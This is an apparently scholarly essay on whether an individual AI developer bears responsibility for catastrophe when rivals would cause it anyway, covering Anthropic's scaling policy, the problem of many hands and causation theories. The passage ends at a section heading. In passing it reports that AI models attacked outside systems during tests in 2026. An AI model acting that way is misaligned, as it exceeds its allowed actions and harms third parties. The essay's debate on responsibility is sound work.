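# Overdetermined AI catastrophe and the responsibility of each developer

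## The argument that one developer's restraint changes nothing

An outcome is overdetermined when several acts are together more than enough to cause it, so that no single act was needed. If two people each slip a lethal dose of poison into the same glass, each can say that the other's dose would have been enough. AI development may have this structure. Several companies, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compete to build the most capable AI models, and some of their leaders warn that such models could do immense harm, either through misuse or by slipping out of human control. Catastrophe here means harm from AI on the scale of mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control. If one of these developers stopped, another might cause the same catastrophe anyway.

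Philosophers and courts have long argued over whether an agent is responsible for an outcome that would have happened anyway. The AI case is unusual because developers are discussing the question publicly before the harm occurs, and some cite what their rivals are likely to do as a reason to continue development.

### The argument in premises

The no-difference argument is the argument that a developer has no reason to stop, and bears no blame for going on, because the catastrophe would happen either way. Written out from the developer's point of view, it runs:

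1. If we stop, the other developers will go on.
2. So the catastrophe is as likely if we stop as if we go on.
3. An agent has reason to refrain from an act because of some harm, and is to blame for that harm, only where the act makes a difference to it.
4. So the risk of catastrophe gives us no reason to stop, and we would bear no blame for the catastrophe if we went on.

These steps need different kinds of support. The claim that rivals will continue is a prediction about a handful of companies, so evidence about their plans, money and regulators is relevant to it. The claim that an act can be blameworthy only if it makes a difference is a moral principle, which no fact about the AI industry could confirm. Even if rivals do continue, it does not follow that catastrophe is equally likely, because the world can still be safer with one fewer dangerous project. The argument therefore needs a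 further assumption, usually unstated, that the remaining developers are enough to keep the risk exactly where it was.

Every developer can make this argument at the same time. Each may then be right that the others will keep building AI, partly because the others have reasoned the same way.

The conclusion is also limited to reasons that come from the risk of catastrophe. A developer that had promised to stop under certain conditions would still have a reason to keep that promise, whether or not doing so changed the odds of catastrophe.

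### How developers put it

The clearest corporate statement of this argument is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The previous version committed Anthropic to keeping the risk from its own models at an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. In the new version, Anthropic called the situation a "collective action problem", in which the overall risk depends on many developers and the total is what matters to society. It wrote that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others pressed on without strong ones, that "could result in a world that is less safe", because the least protected projects would set the pace for the whole field and more careful companies would no longer be able to do safety research. The company therefore separated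 the measures it would take regardless of its competitors from recommendations for the whole industry, which it said it could not commit to following alone.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a version of this argument to Time magazine, saying it did not make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, which quotes him, also reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation.

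Anthropic's passage makes a stronger claim than futility, which would mean only that stopping leaves the risk unchanged. Anthropic said that stopping alone could raise the risk, which, if true, is a positive reason to continue. It also conceded in the same paragraph that "this situation has not yet arisen", so it rewrote its commitments on the basis of a forecast. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, keeps the concession word for word.

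How much Anthropic gave up is disputed. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI analysis by Williams and Freund, traces an "escape clause" through the earlier versions of the policy. The original 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The second version also let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was passing, or about to pass, one of the danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the 2026 revision, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always flagged that it might revise key commitments if others did not adhere to similar ones, though he granted that readers could easily get a different impression. One commenter on that post reported hearing from Anthropic staff, more than a dozen times,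 that the policy did bind the company. If staff made such promises, the no-difference argument cannot justify setting them aside, for the reason given above.

The July version sets a procedure for using this reasoning. Anthropic defines "marginal risk analysis" as arguing that its own systems add relatively less risk given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If such an analysis plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the company's risk report. The company also commits to acknowledging when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if its marginal contribution is small. The word "unavoidably" treats the rivals' share of the risk as fixed, which is what the argument has to establish.

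In an appendix to the same document, Anthropic makes a commitment that depends on its prediction about rivals. If it has a model that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances, but does not commit to doing so.

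When Anthropic announced the February revision, it also said that one company might be unable to build some of the strongest safeguards (Anthropic, 2026). This reason is easy to confuse with futility. The company's example was a security standard meant to stop the most capable state-backed hackers from stealing a model, which the research institute RAND had called "currently not possible". This inability may excuse a developer for lacking the safeguard, but it does not show that the developer had to build the model that needed it.

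### Futility, replacement and safer presence

Defenders of continued development tend to conflate three claims. *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), by the AI-safety researcher Nate Soares, attributes two of them to the leaders of AI companies: that they "can't stop the train" and that they can "race more safely than the competition". The three claims would be true under different conditions, and not all of them support the argument that one developer's restraint changes nothing.

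The futility claim is that stopping would not lower the risk, but it does not include a reason. One possible reason is that rivals have already built systems dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe, and nothing the developer does now will affect them.

According to the replacement claim, one developer's restraint causes another agent to do what the developer would have done. Customers, investors and researchers leave the company that stops and help a competitor build the same thing. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, made a claim of this type in *We Must Pace the Frontier* when he wrote that not building the technology either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". Replacement does not necessarily make restraint futile, since the replacement may arrive later, be more careful, or fail. Restraint can also be futile without any replacement,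 as when rivals were going to act regardless of who dropped out.

The safer-presence claim is that the risk is lower with this developer at the frontier than without it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gave this as the reason for founding Anthropic, saying it could reduce the overall risk "compared to what it would be if we didn't exist". By his account, Anthropic does this by developing and publishing safety techniques that others can adopt, and by attracting recruits through responsible practices. He asks those recruits to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practices.

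This last claim implies that the developer makes a difference. If Anthropic's presence lowers the risk, then the catastrophe is not equally likely with and without Anthropic, and the no-difference argument fails at its second step. The developer can still defend its presence by its good results, but that is harder to prove. Instead of showing what rivals would do, it has to compare how the whole industry would develop with and without it, counting the harm done by competing as well as the good. Amodei himself allows that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects on this ground that a developer that races in order to set an example also draws its rivals into the race, which is not worth it if the standard it sets is still too low. If the harm turns out to outweigh the good, the developer has made the world more dangerous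 and can no longer argue that it changed nothing.

A developer can consistently claim both that stopping would change nothing and that its presence makes AI development safer only if the two claims concern different acts. "Stopping" might mean delaying for some weeks, cancelling one training run, or leaving the field for good. A short delay might change nothing while a permanent exit changed a great deal, or the reverse. Developers have already tried short delays. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI halted some training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, and Anthropic for several weeks, after their models attacked outside systems during tests. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei disclosed another delay in November. Anthropic had put off the main training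 of its next model by at least six weeks, on its own initiative and with no incident to prompt it, mainly to improve security and alignment (getting a model to behave as its makers intend). This shows that Anthropic thinks some unilateral restraint is worth a real commercial cost, which would be odd if it believed its restraint changed nothing, though none of these delays shows what a long halt by one company would do.

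Amodei's stated views also conflict with the no-difference argument. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but partly because he believes AI can be built safely, and he adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The no-difference argument implies that stopping then would be a mistake, because if rivals will go on regardless, learning that the technology cannot be made safe gives a developer no more reason to stop than it had before.

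### Six questions that come apart

"Is the developer responsible?" can mean at least six things:

- Did it cause the catastrophe?
- Did it make a difference to whether, when or how the catastrophe happened?
- Did it act wrongly?
- Is it to blame?
- Is it legally liable?
- What should it do now?

A developer whose system kills a great many people has caused their deaths in the ordinary sense, even if a rival's system would have killed them later, though it is harder to decide how a formal test of causation should treat such a case. A developer can act wrongly without causing harm, by taking an outrageous risk that happens to cause none. It can also act wrongly but deserve little blame, if it had no way of knowing how dangerous its system was. Liability depends on rules that legislators and courts adopt for their own purposes, such as compensating victims. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes,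 Amodei says that AI companies should be responsible for the harms they cause when they fail to take reasonable care, with responsibility divided according to fault. This proposal concerns who should pay, and a company could accept it in full while denying that it was blameworthy for entering the race.

The no-difference argument applies one premise to both blame and obligation, yet the answers may differ. Blame concerns what a developer did, given what it knew and could control, after it is settled who released what, whereas obligation concerns a choice the developer must make before it knows whose system will prove dangerous or how its rivals will respond. If stopping really would have changed nothing, it is hard to defend a demand to stop by pointing to its results, but the victims might still blame the company that built the system that harmed them. In the case of extinction, nobody would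 be left to blame the company, so anyone who wants to pass that judgement has to do so in advance and conditionally.

A developer deciding what to do next also has more options than stopping or continuing. Soares is not confident about whether it is moral to build a dangerous technology because one can do it more safely than the competition, but he is confident that anyone who does so takes on "an even greater responsibility" to change the circumstances that seem to force the choice. Anthropic's policy includes a modest version of this idea. If the company cites marginal risk to justify going ahead when industry-wide risk is high, it must report what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

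### Four test cases

Whether the no-difference argument works depends on how the developers' acts combine. Four simplified cases, with developers A, B and C, cover the main possibilities.

| Case | What happens | If A alone had stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous case | A, B and C each release a system that is enough by itself for the catastrophe, all at once | The same catastrophe at the same time |
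| First-mover case | A's system causes the catastrophe; B's would have caused it some months later | A catastrophe some months later, caused by B |
| Threshold case | Any two of the three developers' contributions are enough for the catastrophe, and all three contribute | The same catastrophe, from B and C |
| Chance case | Each developer that goes on has its own probability of causing the catastrophe | A different probability of catastrophe, depending on how B and C respond |

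The simultaneous and threshold cases are overdetermined. In the simultaneous case a single system is enough to cause the catastrophe, while in the threshold case no developer could cause it alone. The first-mover case is one of preemption, in which one act causes an outcome and so prevents another act from causing it. The gap of some months is realistic. Amodei, explaining why a six-week delay was substantial, wrote that the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". Even a few months' delay matters, because it gives everyone alive that much more life and gives someone a chance to prevent the catastrophe.

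The chance case is the closest to a real developer's decision, and it gives little support to the claim that restraint is futile. Suppose, for illustration, that each of three developers has an independent 10 percent probability of causing the catastrophe. The probability that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent. If A stops and nothing else changes, it falls to 1 − 0.9², or 19 percent. A's restraint makes no difference only if it raises the probability for B and for C from 10 percent to about 14.6 percent each. Stopping helps if the increase is smaller than that, but if it is larger, stopping alone leaves the world less safe, which is the outcome Anthropic warned about.

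## The problem of many hands

The four cases above treat each developer as one person making one choice, but a developer is a company whose researchers, managers, directors and investors all contribute to what it releases, and it is one of several in the race. The problem of many hands is that when many people contribute to a harm, the group can seem responsible for it although it is hard to hold any member responsible. A developer could use this problem as a defence alongside the no-difference argument, by saying that the blame belongs to the whole industry and so to no company in particular.

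### From public officials to software

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). Many officials contribute to a government's decisions in many ways, so it is difficult to say who is morally responsible for the results. People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top or everyone together. Thompson thought both responses distort the idea of responsibility, and preferred to ask what each official had caused and chosen.

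In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing. She listed many hands as one of four barriers to accountability, along with software bugs, the habit of blaming the computer, and companies that own software without accepting liability for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* explains that computing makes the problem worse because people and machines share tasks, which makes it hard to connect one person's act directly to the harm.

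Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart gave a stricter definition in a 2015 book. According to the review *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they hold that the problem occurs when it is reasonable to hold a group morally responsible for an outcome, but "none of the individuals can reasonably be held morally responsible" for it. Thompson's version leaves open that a careful inquiry could find responsible individuals, while the 2015 definition rules this out. The book also describes a separate version of the problem for each of five meanings of responsibility, including blame, liability and obligation, so a group might have the problem with blame even when it is clear who is liable.

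### How blame can miss everyone

Philosophers give different lists of the conditions for blame, but five conditions recur. Each can fail for every member of a group that has done something terrible:

- Agency: the person must be able to tell right from wrong and act accordingly. In a crowd that panics and tramples people, perhaps nobody can at that moment. Among the staff of an organisation this condition rarely fails.
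- Causal connection: the person's conduct must have contributed to the harm. If nine directors vote unanimously for a reckless plan, each can say that it would have passed anyway, although some tests of causation count each vote as a cause even so.
- Knowledge: the person must have known about the danger, or been able to find out. One engineer may know that a door does not close properly and another that its warning light is broken, while nobody knows both.
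- Freedom: the person must have had a reasonable alternative. In an example from Braham and van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation*, a bank teller is not responsible for a robbery that the teller could have stopped only at serious risk to life. Every member of a firing squad may be in a similar position if the penalty for refusing is death.
- Wrongdoing: the person must have done something wrong. Each of a hundred farms may use a modest, legal amount of fertiliser, and together they may poison a lake.

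People can also fail to meet different conditions for responsibility. After an accident, it may turn out that the engineer did not know of the danger, the manager had no alternative, and the director's vote did not affect the outcome.

The discursive dilemma, a voting puzzle, shows how this could happen at an AI developer. Suppose a developer has a safety board with three members, Ada, Ben and Cleo. Under its rules, the board votes separately on three questions, and the company releases a model if a majority answers yes to each. This example adapts a three-judge court that List (2019) uses for the same purpose in *Group Responsibility*.

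| | Free of dangerous capabilities? | Secure against theft? | Possible to monitor? | Should we release it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Cleo | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The company releases the model because every question has two yes votes, even though all three members think it should not. Suppose Ada was right about monitoring and the model causes a catastrophe. The board members are competent adults, so their agency is not in doubt. Each is also causally connected to the catastrophe, since changing any single yes to a no would have stopped the release. Each also knew of a reason not to release the model. Their only remaining defence is that none of them did anything wrong, because each answered the questions honestly, as the job required, and opposed the release. The philosopher Philip Pettit concluded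 from such cases that no individual is responsible for the result.

Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees replied in 2011 that each member could have voted no on all three questions. If insincere voting is acceptable, all three are responsible, because each could have made the bad decision less likely but did not. The objection to asking for dishonest votes looks weak when a board member expects mass death, even if it has some force when a committee is hiring a lecturer. Ada, Ben and Cleo could also have demanded a vote on the release itself, in which all three would honestly have voted no.

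### When a responsibility void can arise

Braham and van Hees define a responsibility void as a situation in which several people's actions lead to an outcome for which none of them is responsible. In their 2011 work, they looked for voids in committees and, according to Da Silva's *Responsibility Gaps* (2024), distinguished three kinds: causal voids, in which the members lack a causal role; epistemic voids, in which they lack the relevant knowledge; and normative voids, in which they lack an acceptable alternative. They found that each kind can occur, but under conditions so restrictive that voids matter less than philosophers had supposed.

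In one of their later examples, which involves no committee, two friends agree to meet but forget to say where. Each picks one of two equally likely places, and they miss each other. Neither is responsible for the failed meeting, because neither had an option with a lower chance of failure. If one of them had had the other's phone number, there would have been no responsibility void.

Unlike the friends, a rival developer that can decline to release a system has an option that makes it less likely to contribute to a catastrophe. For Braham and van Hees, this is the kind of alternative that matters for responsibility, even if the developer cannot control whether the catastrophe happens.

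In their later paper, they prove that for a large class of decision procedures in which no one person can dictate the outcome, the only way to rule out voids is to accept fragmentation, where different people are responsible for different features of the outcome. In one of their examples, a committee hires Ben, a social choice theorist, on the chair's casting vote after a three-way tie. A member who voted for Alice, another social choice theorist, shares responsibility for the choice of field but not for the choice of a man. Blame for an AI catastrophe might divide similarly, with one developer responsible for the fact that it happened this year and another for blocking the safety rules that might have prevented it.

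*Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) contains a related theorem. If everyone has perfect information, the only procedures that never leave a responsibility gap are "elected dictatorships", roughly those that end by putting the decision in one member's hands. A company can give its chief executive or board the final say over a release, but nobody has that power over the whole industry.

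### Holding the company itself responsible

List, building on joint work with Pettit, proposes that an organised group can be responsible over and above its members. Their leading example is the Herald of Free Enterprise, a car ferry that sank after leaving Zeebrugge in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found very bad safety standards throughout the operating company, but the courts found no individual responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm.

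List acknowledges that wanting someone to blame does not show that the company is to blame, since some harms may leave a shortfall of responsibility. He therefore sets conditions that any responsible entity must meet, human or not. It must be able to make moral judgements about its choices and act on them, have access to the relevant information, and control what it does. A company can meet all three conditions. Its board can consider a less risky plan and reject it, much as a person can. List suggests that governments could require powerful organisations to show that they meet these conditions before allowing them to operate. Under such a rule, a company as badly run as the ferry operator might never have received a licence.

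In *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, Thompson (2014) accepts that organisations can bear some responsibility but objects to stopping there. If only the organisation is responsible, he argues, its members are either all equally to blame or all excused, whatever each of them did. He recommends describing the failure more narrowly. For example, perhaps no one person caused a massive oil spill, but an investigator may well be able to find out who skipped the usual precautions when drilling the well. He also wants organisations to name overseers in advance to find and correct structural defects, so that everyone knows whom to blame if the defects are not corrected. He concedes that, even then, a large disaster can exceed the sum of what any individuals did.

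List and Pettit's proposal fits a single developer much better than a group of rivals. Anthropic has a board, stated goals and a written procedure for deciding whether to go ahead with a model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind share no board and have no way of making decisions as a group, so there is no group agent to blame for the race. In this respect they resemble List's example of an unorganised group, the pedestrians in a stampede.

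This result does not help a developer much. List quotes an argument that the philosopher Virginia Held made in 1970. An organised group can be responsible for something without each member being responsible, because the group acts through a decision procedure that no member controls. An unorganised collection has no such procedure and is nothing more than its members, so if the collection is responsible, each member is too. Held's argument implies that anyone who blames "the AI industry" for a catastrophe must also blame each developer in it. A developer can avoid this conclusion only by denying that an unorganised set of companies can be responsible for anything, but critics can then still judge each company on its own conduct.

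Rival AI developers fit what van de Poel and his co-authors call an "occasional collection" better than they fit the model of a company or a stampede. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the term describes people who have no collective aim but can reasonably be expected to organise to prevent harm. The case study is a manure-processing plant in the Netherlands, which involved farmers, agricultural organisations and a ministry. If rival developers are such a collection, they may be to blame for never having organised, as well as for what each of them built.

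### Many hands and unpredictable machines

The problem of many hands is different inside a company than among rival companies. Inside one developer, the company itself can be held responsible, and the remaining question is how much of the blame belongs to the chief executive, the safety team or an engineer who raised no objection. Among rivals, it may be clear exactly what each company did, but the outcome depends on how their acts combined, and there is no larger agent to hold responsible for it. Better internal record-keeping would help divide responsibility among staff but would do little to settle how several companies share the blame.

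Both of these differ from the "responsibility gap" that some philosophers attribute to AI. Da Silva traces this idea to Andreas Matthias's 2004 work on machines that learn and Robert Sparrow's 2007 work on autonomous weapons. In Matthias's example, a system learns to recognise lung cancer from images of tissue. Its makers have taken great care that it does not miss a cancer, but much less care about false alarms, which can do serious financial and emotional damage. When a learning system makes an error that its makers could not reasonably have predicted, they may lack the knowledge and control that blame requires, and the machine is not a moral agent. This gap could arise with one programmer and one machine, whereas the problem of many hands can arise when people use ordinary tools that work exactly as intended.

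A developer that lost control of its model would have a weak defence if it could say only that nobody foresaw the particular act. Thompson argues that an executive can be responsible without having foreseen which subordinates would neglect which procedure, because some kinds of failure are common enough that a competent official should guard against them. The same standard seems fair for AI. Models belonging to OpenAI and Anthropic attacked outside systems during tests in 2026, so both companies now know that this kind of failure happens, even if they cannot predict the next target.

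### Which conditions fail for rival developers

The standard examples of many hands involve large numbers of people who each do a little and know little about the others. Van de Poel and Sand call it eccentric to hold everyone individually responsible for the whole of excessive climate change, which is obviously beyond any individual's control. There are only a handful of leading AI developers, and in the simultaneous and first-mover cases a single developer's system is enough to cause the whole catastrophe. These developers also watch one another closely enough for Amodei to estimate how many months apart they are.

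It is hard to dispute that companies with boards and formal release procedures have agency. Their freedom is harder to establish, because investors and competitors press them to continue. But OpenAI and Anthropic have both halted training for weeks at a time, so some restraint is possible. A company that halted for longer might lose its position or even fail. That loss would be serious but not comparable to the bank teller's, since a company's owners and staff can survive its failure.

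Ignorance excuses these companies less than it excuses most people in the classic cases. *Is Ignorance of Climate Change Culpable?* considers an energy company's chief executive who does not know that a strategy will lead to billions of tons of avoidable carbon dioxide. The article says it is plausible that someone who did not know and could not have known about a bad outcome is not to blame for it. But leading AI developers publish assessments of the dangers of their own models, and some of their leaders warn of catastrophe in public, so they could not plausibly say afterwards that the possibility had never occurred to them.

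Developers could say that they did not know how likely a catastrophe was. Van de Poel and Sand note that with new technologies such as AI, people may not know the exact risks. This makes developers different from a company that knows its factory is poisoning a river. A developer that had tested its system thoroughly and had good reasons to think it safe would deserve less blame for a disaster than one that expected the disaster and went ahead. But a developer can know that its system might kill a great many people without knowing how likely that is, and this knowledge already calls for precautions. A developer also has some control over how uncertain it is, because it decides how much to test before release, and it has a commercial interest in concluding that the risk is low.

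The developers' other excuse is that the law limits what they can do together. Competition law in the United States and the European Union restricts agreements between competitors to limit output, and a joint decision to delay new models might count as one. If so, it is less fair to blame the companies for not organising. Each developer could still legally stop alone. American law also generally allows competitors to lobby the government together, so they could ask for a rule that binds all of them, or for an exemption that would let them agree on a delay. If a developer says competition law prevented it from coordinating, critics can reasonably ask whether it sought such a rule or exemption.

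## Causing what would have happened anyway

A developer that cannot plead ignorance, commercial pressure or competition law may still argue that its release did not cause the catastrophe because a rival's system would have brought it about anyway. This argument relies on the but-for test, under which an act caused an outcome only if the outcome would not have happened without it. In *Causation*, Wright and Puppe (2024) describe this test as the dominant criterion in modern philosophy, law and economics, and argue that it is inadequate.

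### Three releases and no cause

If developer A alone had held back in the simultaneous case, B's and C's systems would have caused the same catastrophe at the same moment, so A's release fails the but-for test. B's and C's releases fail it for the same reason. By this test, no developer caused the catastrophe, although nobody would have died if all three had held back.

The threshold case has the same result, because removing any one contribution leaves two, which are enough. In the first-mover case, if A had not released its system, B's would have caused a catastrophe some months later, so A fails the test. B also fails it, because A's system would have caused the catastrophe whether or not B released its own. That result is right for B, whose system harmed nobody, but very hard to accept for A, whose system caused the deaths.

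Under the but-for test, developers can also stop counting as causes when more people do wrong. If only A and B had contributed in the threshold case, each contribution would have been essential, so each developer would have been a cause. Once C also contributes, no single contribution is essential, and none of the three developers counts as a cause. The test would therefore give two developers who were worried about blame a reason to recruit a third.

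Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, calls the but-for test "painfully inadequate" as a general definition, though many legal texts still officially endorse it. Not everyone thinks all three cases count against it. The philosopher David Lewis (2000), in *Causation As Influence*, thought it unclear what to say when several acts have an equal claim to be the cause, since each might be a cause or only their combination might be. He therefore refused to judge theories by such cases. But he had no such doubts about preemption, and he thought a theory that gets those cases wrong has failed.

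### Early and late preemption

Lewis's own theory, from 1973, extends but-for dependence to chains of events. One event causes another if a series of events connects them, each of which would not have happened without the one before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) illustrates this with two assassins who take aim at a dictator. The first fires and kills him. The second sees her pull the trigger and does not shoot.

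The dictator's death does not depend on the first assassin taking aim, because her partner would have fired if she had not. But the death does depend on her bullet once it is in mid-air, because by then her partner has given up, and the bullet would not be there if she had not taken aim. Two steps of but-for dependence therefore connect her to the death, and none connect her partner to it. This is early preemption, in which something cuts off the backup process before the main process is complete.

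In late preemption, the backup cause fails only because the outcome has already happened. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle was. The chain of dependence between Suzy's throw and the shattering breaks because, while her rock is in mid-air, Billy's is too, so even at that stage the bottle would have shattered without hers.

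The first-mover case could be either early or late preemption. If B cancels its release when it sees A's, the preemption is early, and Lewis's chains make A a cause. If B continues until the catastrophe destroys its project, the preemption is late. B's system is then still on its way at every stage in the spread of A's, so the chains do not show that A is a cause. Late preemption is more likely, because competitors seldom abandon a product when a rival releases one first.

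Relying on chains also has a drawback. In an example by the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and then walks on. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking allowed the hiker to keep walking. If causation always passes along a chain, the boulder therefore caused the hiker to keep walking. Lewis accepted this conclusion, but many others take it as a reason to doubt that causation always passes along a chain.

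### The NESS test

The legal scholar Richard Wright took a different approach in *Causation in Tort Law* (1985). Building on work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, he proposed the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Under this test, an act is a cause if it belongs to some set of actual conditions that together guaranteed the outcome, and the rest of that set would not have been enough without it.

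Under the but-for test, an act is a cause only if the outcome would not have happened without it, given everything else, including what rivals did. The NESS test instead counts an act as a cause if it is a necessary part of some set of conditions sufficient for the outcome, and that set can leave out the rivals' acts. In the simultaneous case, A's release and the background conditions that made the world vulnerable, such as poorly defended infrastructure, are together enough for the catastrophe. Those background conditions alone are not enough, so A's release is a cause. The same reasoning applies to B and C.

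In the threshold case, A's and B's contributions are together enough to produce the outcome, but B's alone is not, so A is a cause. Pairing B with C shows in the same way that B is a cause, and pairing C with A shows that C is. A third contributor therefore no longer prevents the first two from counting as causes.

Preemption is harder because, in the first-mover case, B's release also seems to belong to a sufficient set: B has a system that will cause a catastrophe within months, and the world is just as vulnerable to it. If that is enough, B is a cause too, although its system never hurt anyone. As Beckers explains it, Wright answers this by distinguishing two kinds of sufficiency. One can deduce from the facts about B's system that a catastrophe will occur, but the system is causally sufficient only if every condition for its doing the damage actually held, at every step. One of those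 conditions was that people were still alive for it to kill when it struck, and this condition failed because A's system had already killed them.

This gives the right answer, but it makes the test less independent. An investigator has to know which process reached completion before applying the test, and in a preemption case that is most of what the investigator is trying to find out. The test is still useful for explaining why A is a cause once the facts are known.

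*Causation and the Law* (Fumerton and Kress, 2001) reported that most scholars saw Wright's analysis as an improvement on Hart and Honoré's, and that no critic had undermined its central idea. In *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes* (2021), Wright claimed that academics generally accepted his analysis and that courts that knew of it increasingly did too.

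Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, raises a more recent objection to NESS that matters a good deal for AI developers. In the example, the faster of two assassins holds fire and the slower one kills the victim. The slower assassin's bullet hits only because the faster one held fire, so holding fire is a necessary element of a set sufficient for the bullet to hit, and the bullet is sufficient for the death. If NESS causes form chains, as Wright intended, holding fire caused the death. Beckers rightly calls this result absurd. By the same reasoning, if A stopped and B's system then caused the catastrophe, A's stopping would be a cause of the catastrophe, so a developer would count as a cause whether it stopped or went on.

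### Writing the cases as equations

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed an account that uses equations to describe how each event depends on others. They published the original definition in 2001 and an updated one in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, then proposed a simpler version, which has three conditions:

- The act and the outcome both actually happened.
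- With some set of other variables (possibly none) frozen at their actual values, changing the act would have prevented the outcome.
- The cause contains nothing superfluous. Without this condition, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

For the first-mover case, let A and B equal 1 if each developer releases its system and 0 if it does not. Let B′ equal 1 if B's system actually does the damage, which it can do only if A's has not done so already. Then:

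- B′ = B and not A
- Catastrophe = A or B′

Both developers go ahead, so A = 1 and B = 1. Then B′ = 0 and the catastrophe happens. To test A, we freeze B′ at its actual value of 0 and change A to 0. The catastrophe's value is then "0 or 0", which is 0, so it does not happen, and A is a cause. To test B, we change B to 0. A is still 1, so the catastrophe happens whatever else we freeze, and B is not a cause.

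The simpler equation "Catastrophe = A or B" would treat the two developers alike. The extra variable records that only A's system did the damage. The imagined situation is odd because A holds back and B releases a lethal system, yet nobody dies. It isolates the effect of A's release through its own route by keeping the backup route inactive, as it actually was.

That technique can give the wrong answer. In another example that Halpern takes from Hall, an engineer flips a railway switch, sending a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on, so the train arrives as it would have anyway. Most people would deny that flipping the switch caused it to arrive. But if the model has a variable for travel on each track, an analyst can freeze "the train took the left track" at its actual value of "no". With that value frozen, if the engineer had not flipped the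 switch, the train would have taken neither track and would not have arrived, so the analysis counts the flip as a cause. Andreas and Guenther (2022) argue that this is a general fault in counterfactual accounts, because the strategy that solves overdetermination and preemption gives the wrong result for switches.

If B was certain to go ahead, the equations for the first-mover case have the same form as those for the railway, so A could claim to have chosen only the route to the same outcome. Halpern deals with the train by excluding imagined situations that are less normal than the actual one, such as a train that ignores its switch. But a lethal system that harms nobody is also abnormal, so the same rule could excuse A. A better answer is that the engineer supplied nothing that moved the train, whereas A built the system that killed people. The equations omit this difference, so people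 can't use them to settle a dispute about causation until they agree on what the variables stand for.

For the simultaneous case, the equation is "Catastrophe = A or B or C", and the two definitions give different results. The original definition allows an analyst to set other variables to values they did not actually have. If B and C are set to 0, the catastrophe happens only if A is 1, so A alone is a cause. Under the modified definition, B and C must keep their actual values of 1 while A changes, so the catastrophe happens whether A is 1 or 0. Only changing all three releases would prevent it. The cause is therefore the three releases together, and each release is part of that cause.

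The definitions differ in the same way on the threshold case. Under the original definition, A is a cause because A's contribution would be decisive if C had dropped out. Under the modified definition, each pair of contributions is a cause, and each developer's contribution belongs to two such pairs.

A developer would gain little by insisting that it was only part of a cause. Halpern notes that what people ordinarily call a cause is often part of a cause in the modified sense. Adding detail to the model can also turn part of a cause into a cause by itself. Suppose there are only two developers, and the model has separate variables for damage by A's system alone, by B's alone and by both together. If we hold the first two at "no" and remove A's release, there is no catastrophe, so A's release is a cause by itself. Halpern defends this result by arguing that anyone who includes the mechanism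 in the model must care how the outcome came about.

The modified definition is stricter because the freedom to imagine different acts led the original to count some strange things as causes. In a 17–2 vote, the original definition counts each of the seventeen winning votes as a cause of the victory, which seems reasonable. But if a third candidate runs and receives no votes, it also counts the two votes against the winner as causes of the victory.

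The NESS and Halpern-Pearl approaches are closer than their formulations suggest. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) gives conditions under which a version of the NESS test is equivalent to the then-current Halpern-Pearl definition. These conditions hold in all the examples Halpern and Pearl had considered.

### Beckers's counterexamples and alternative

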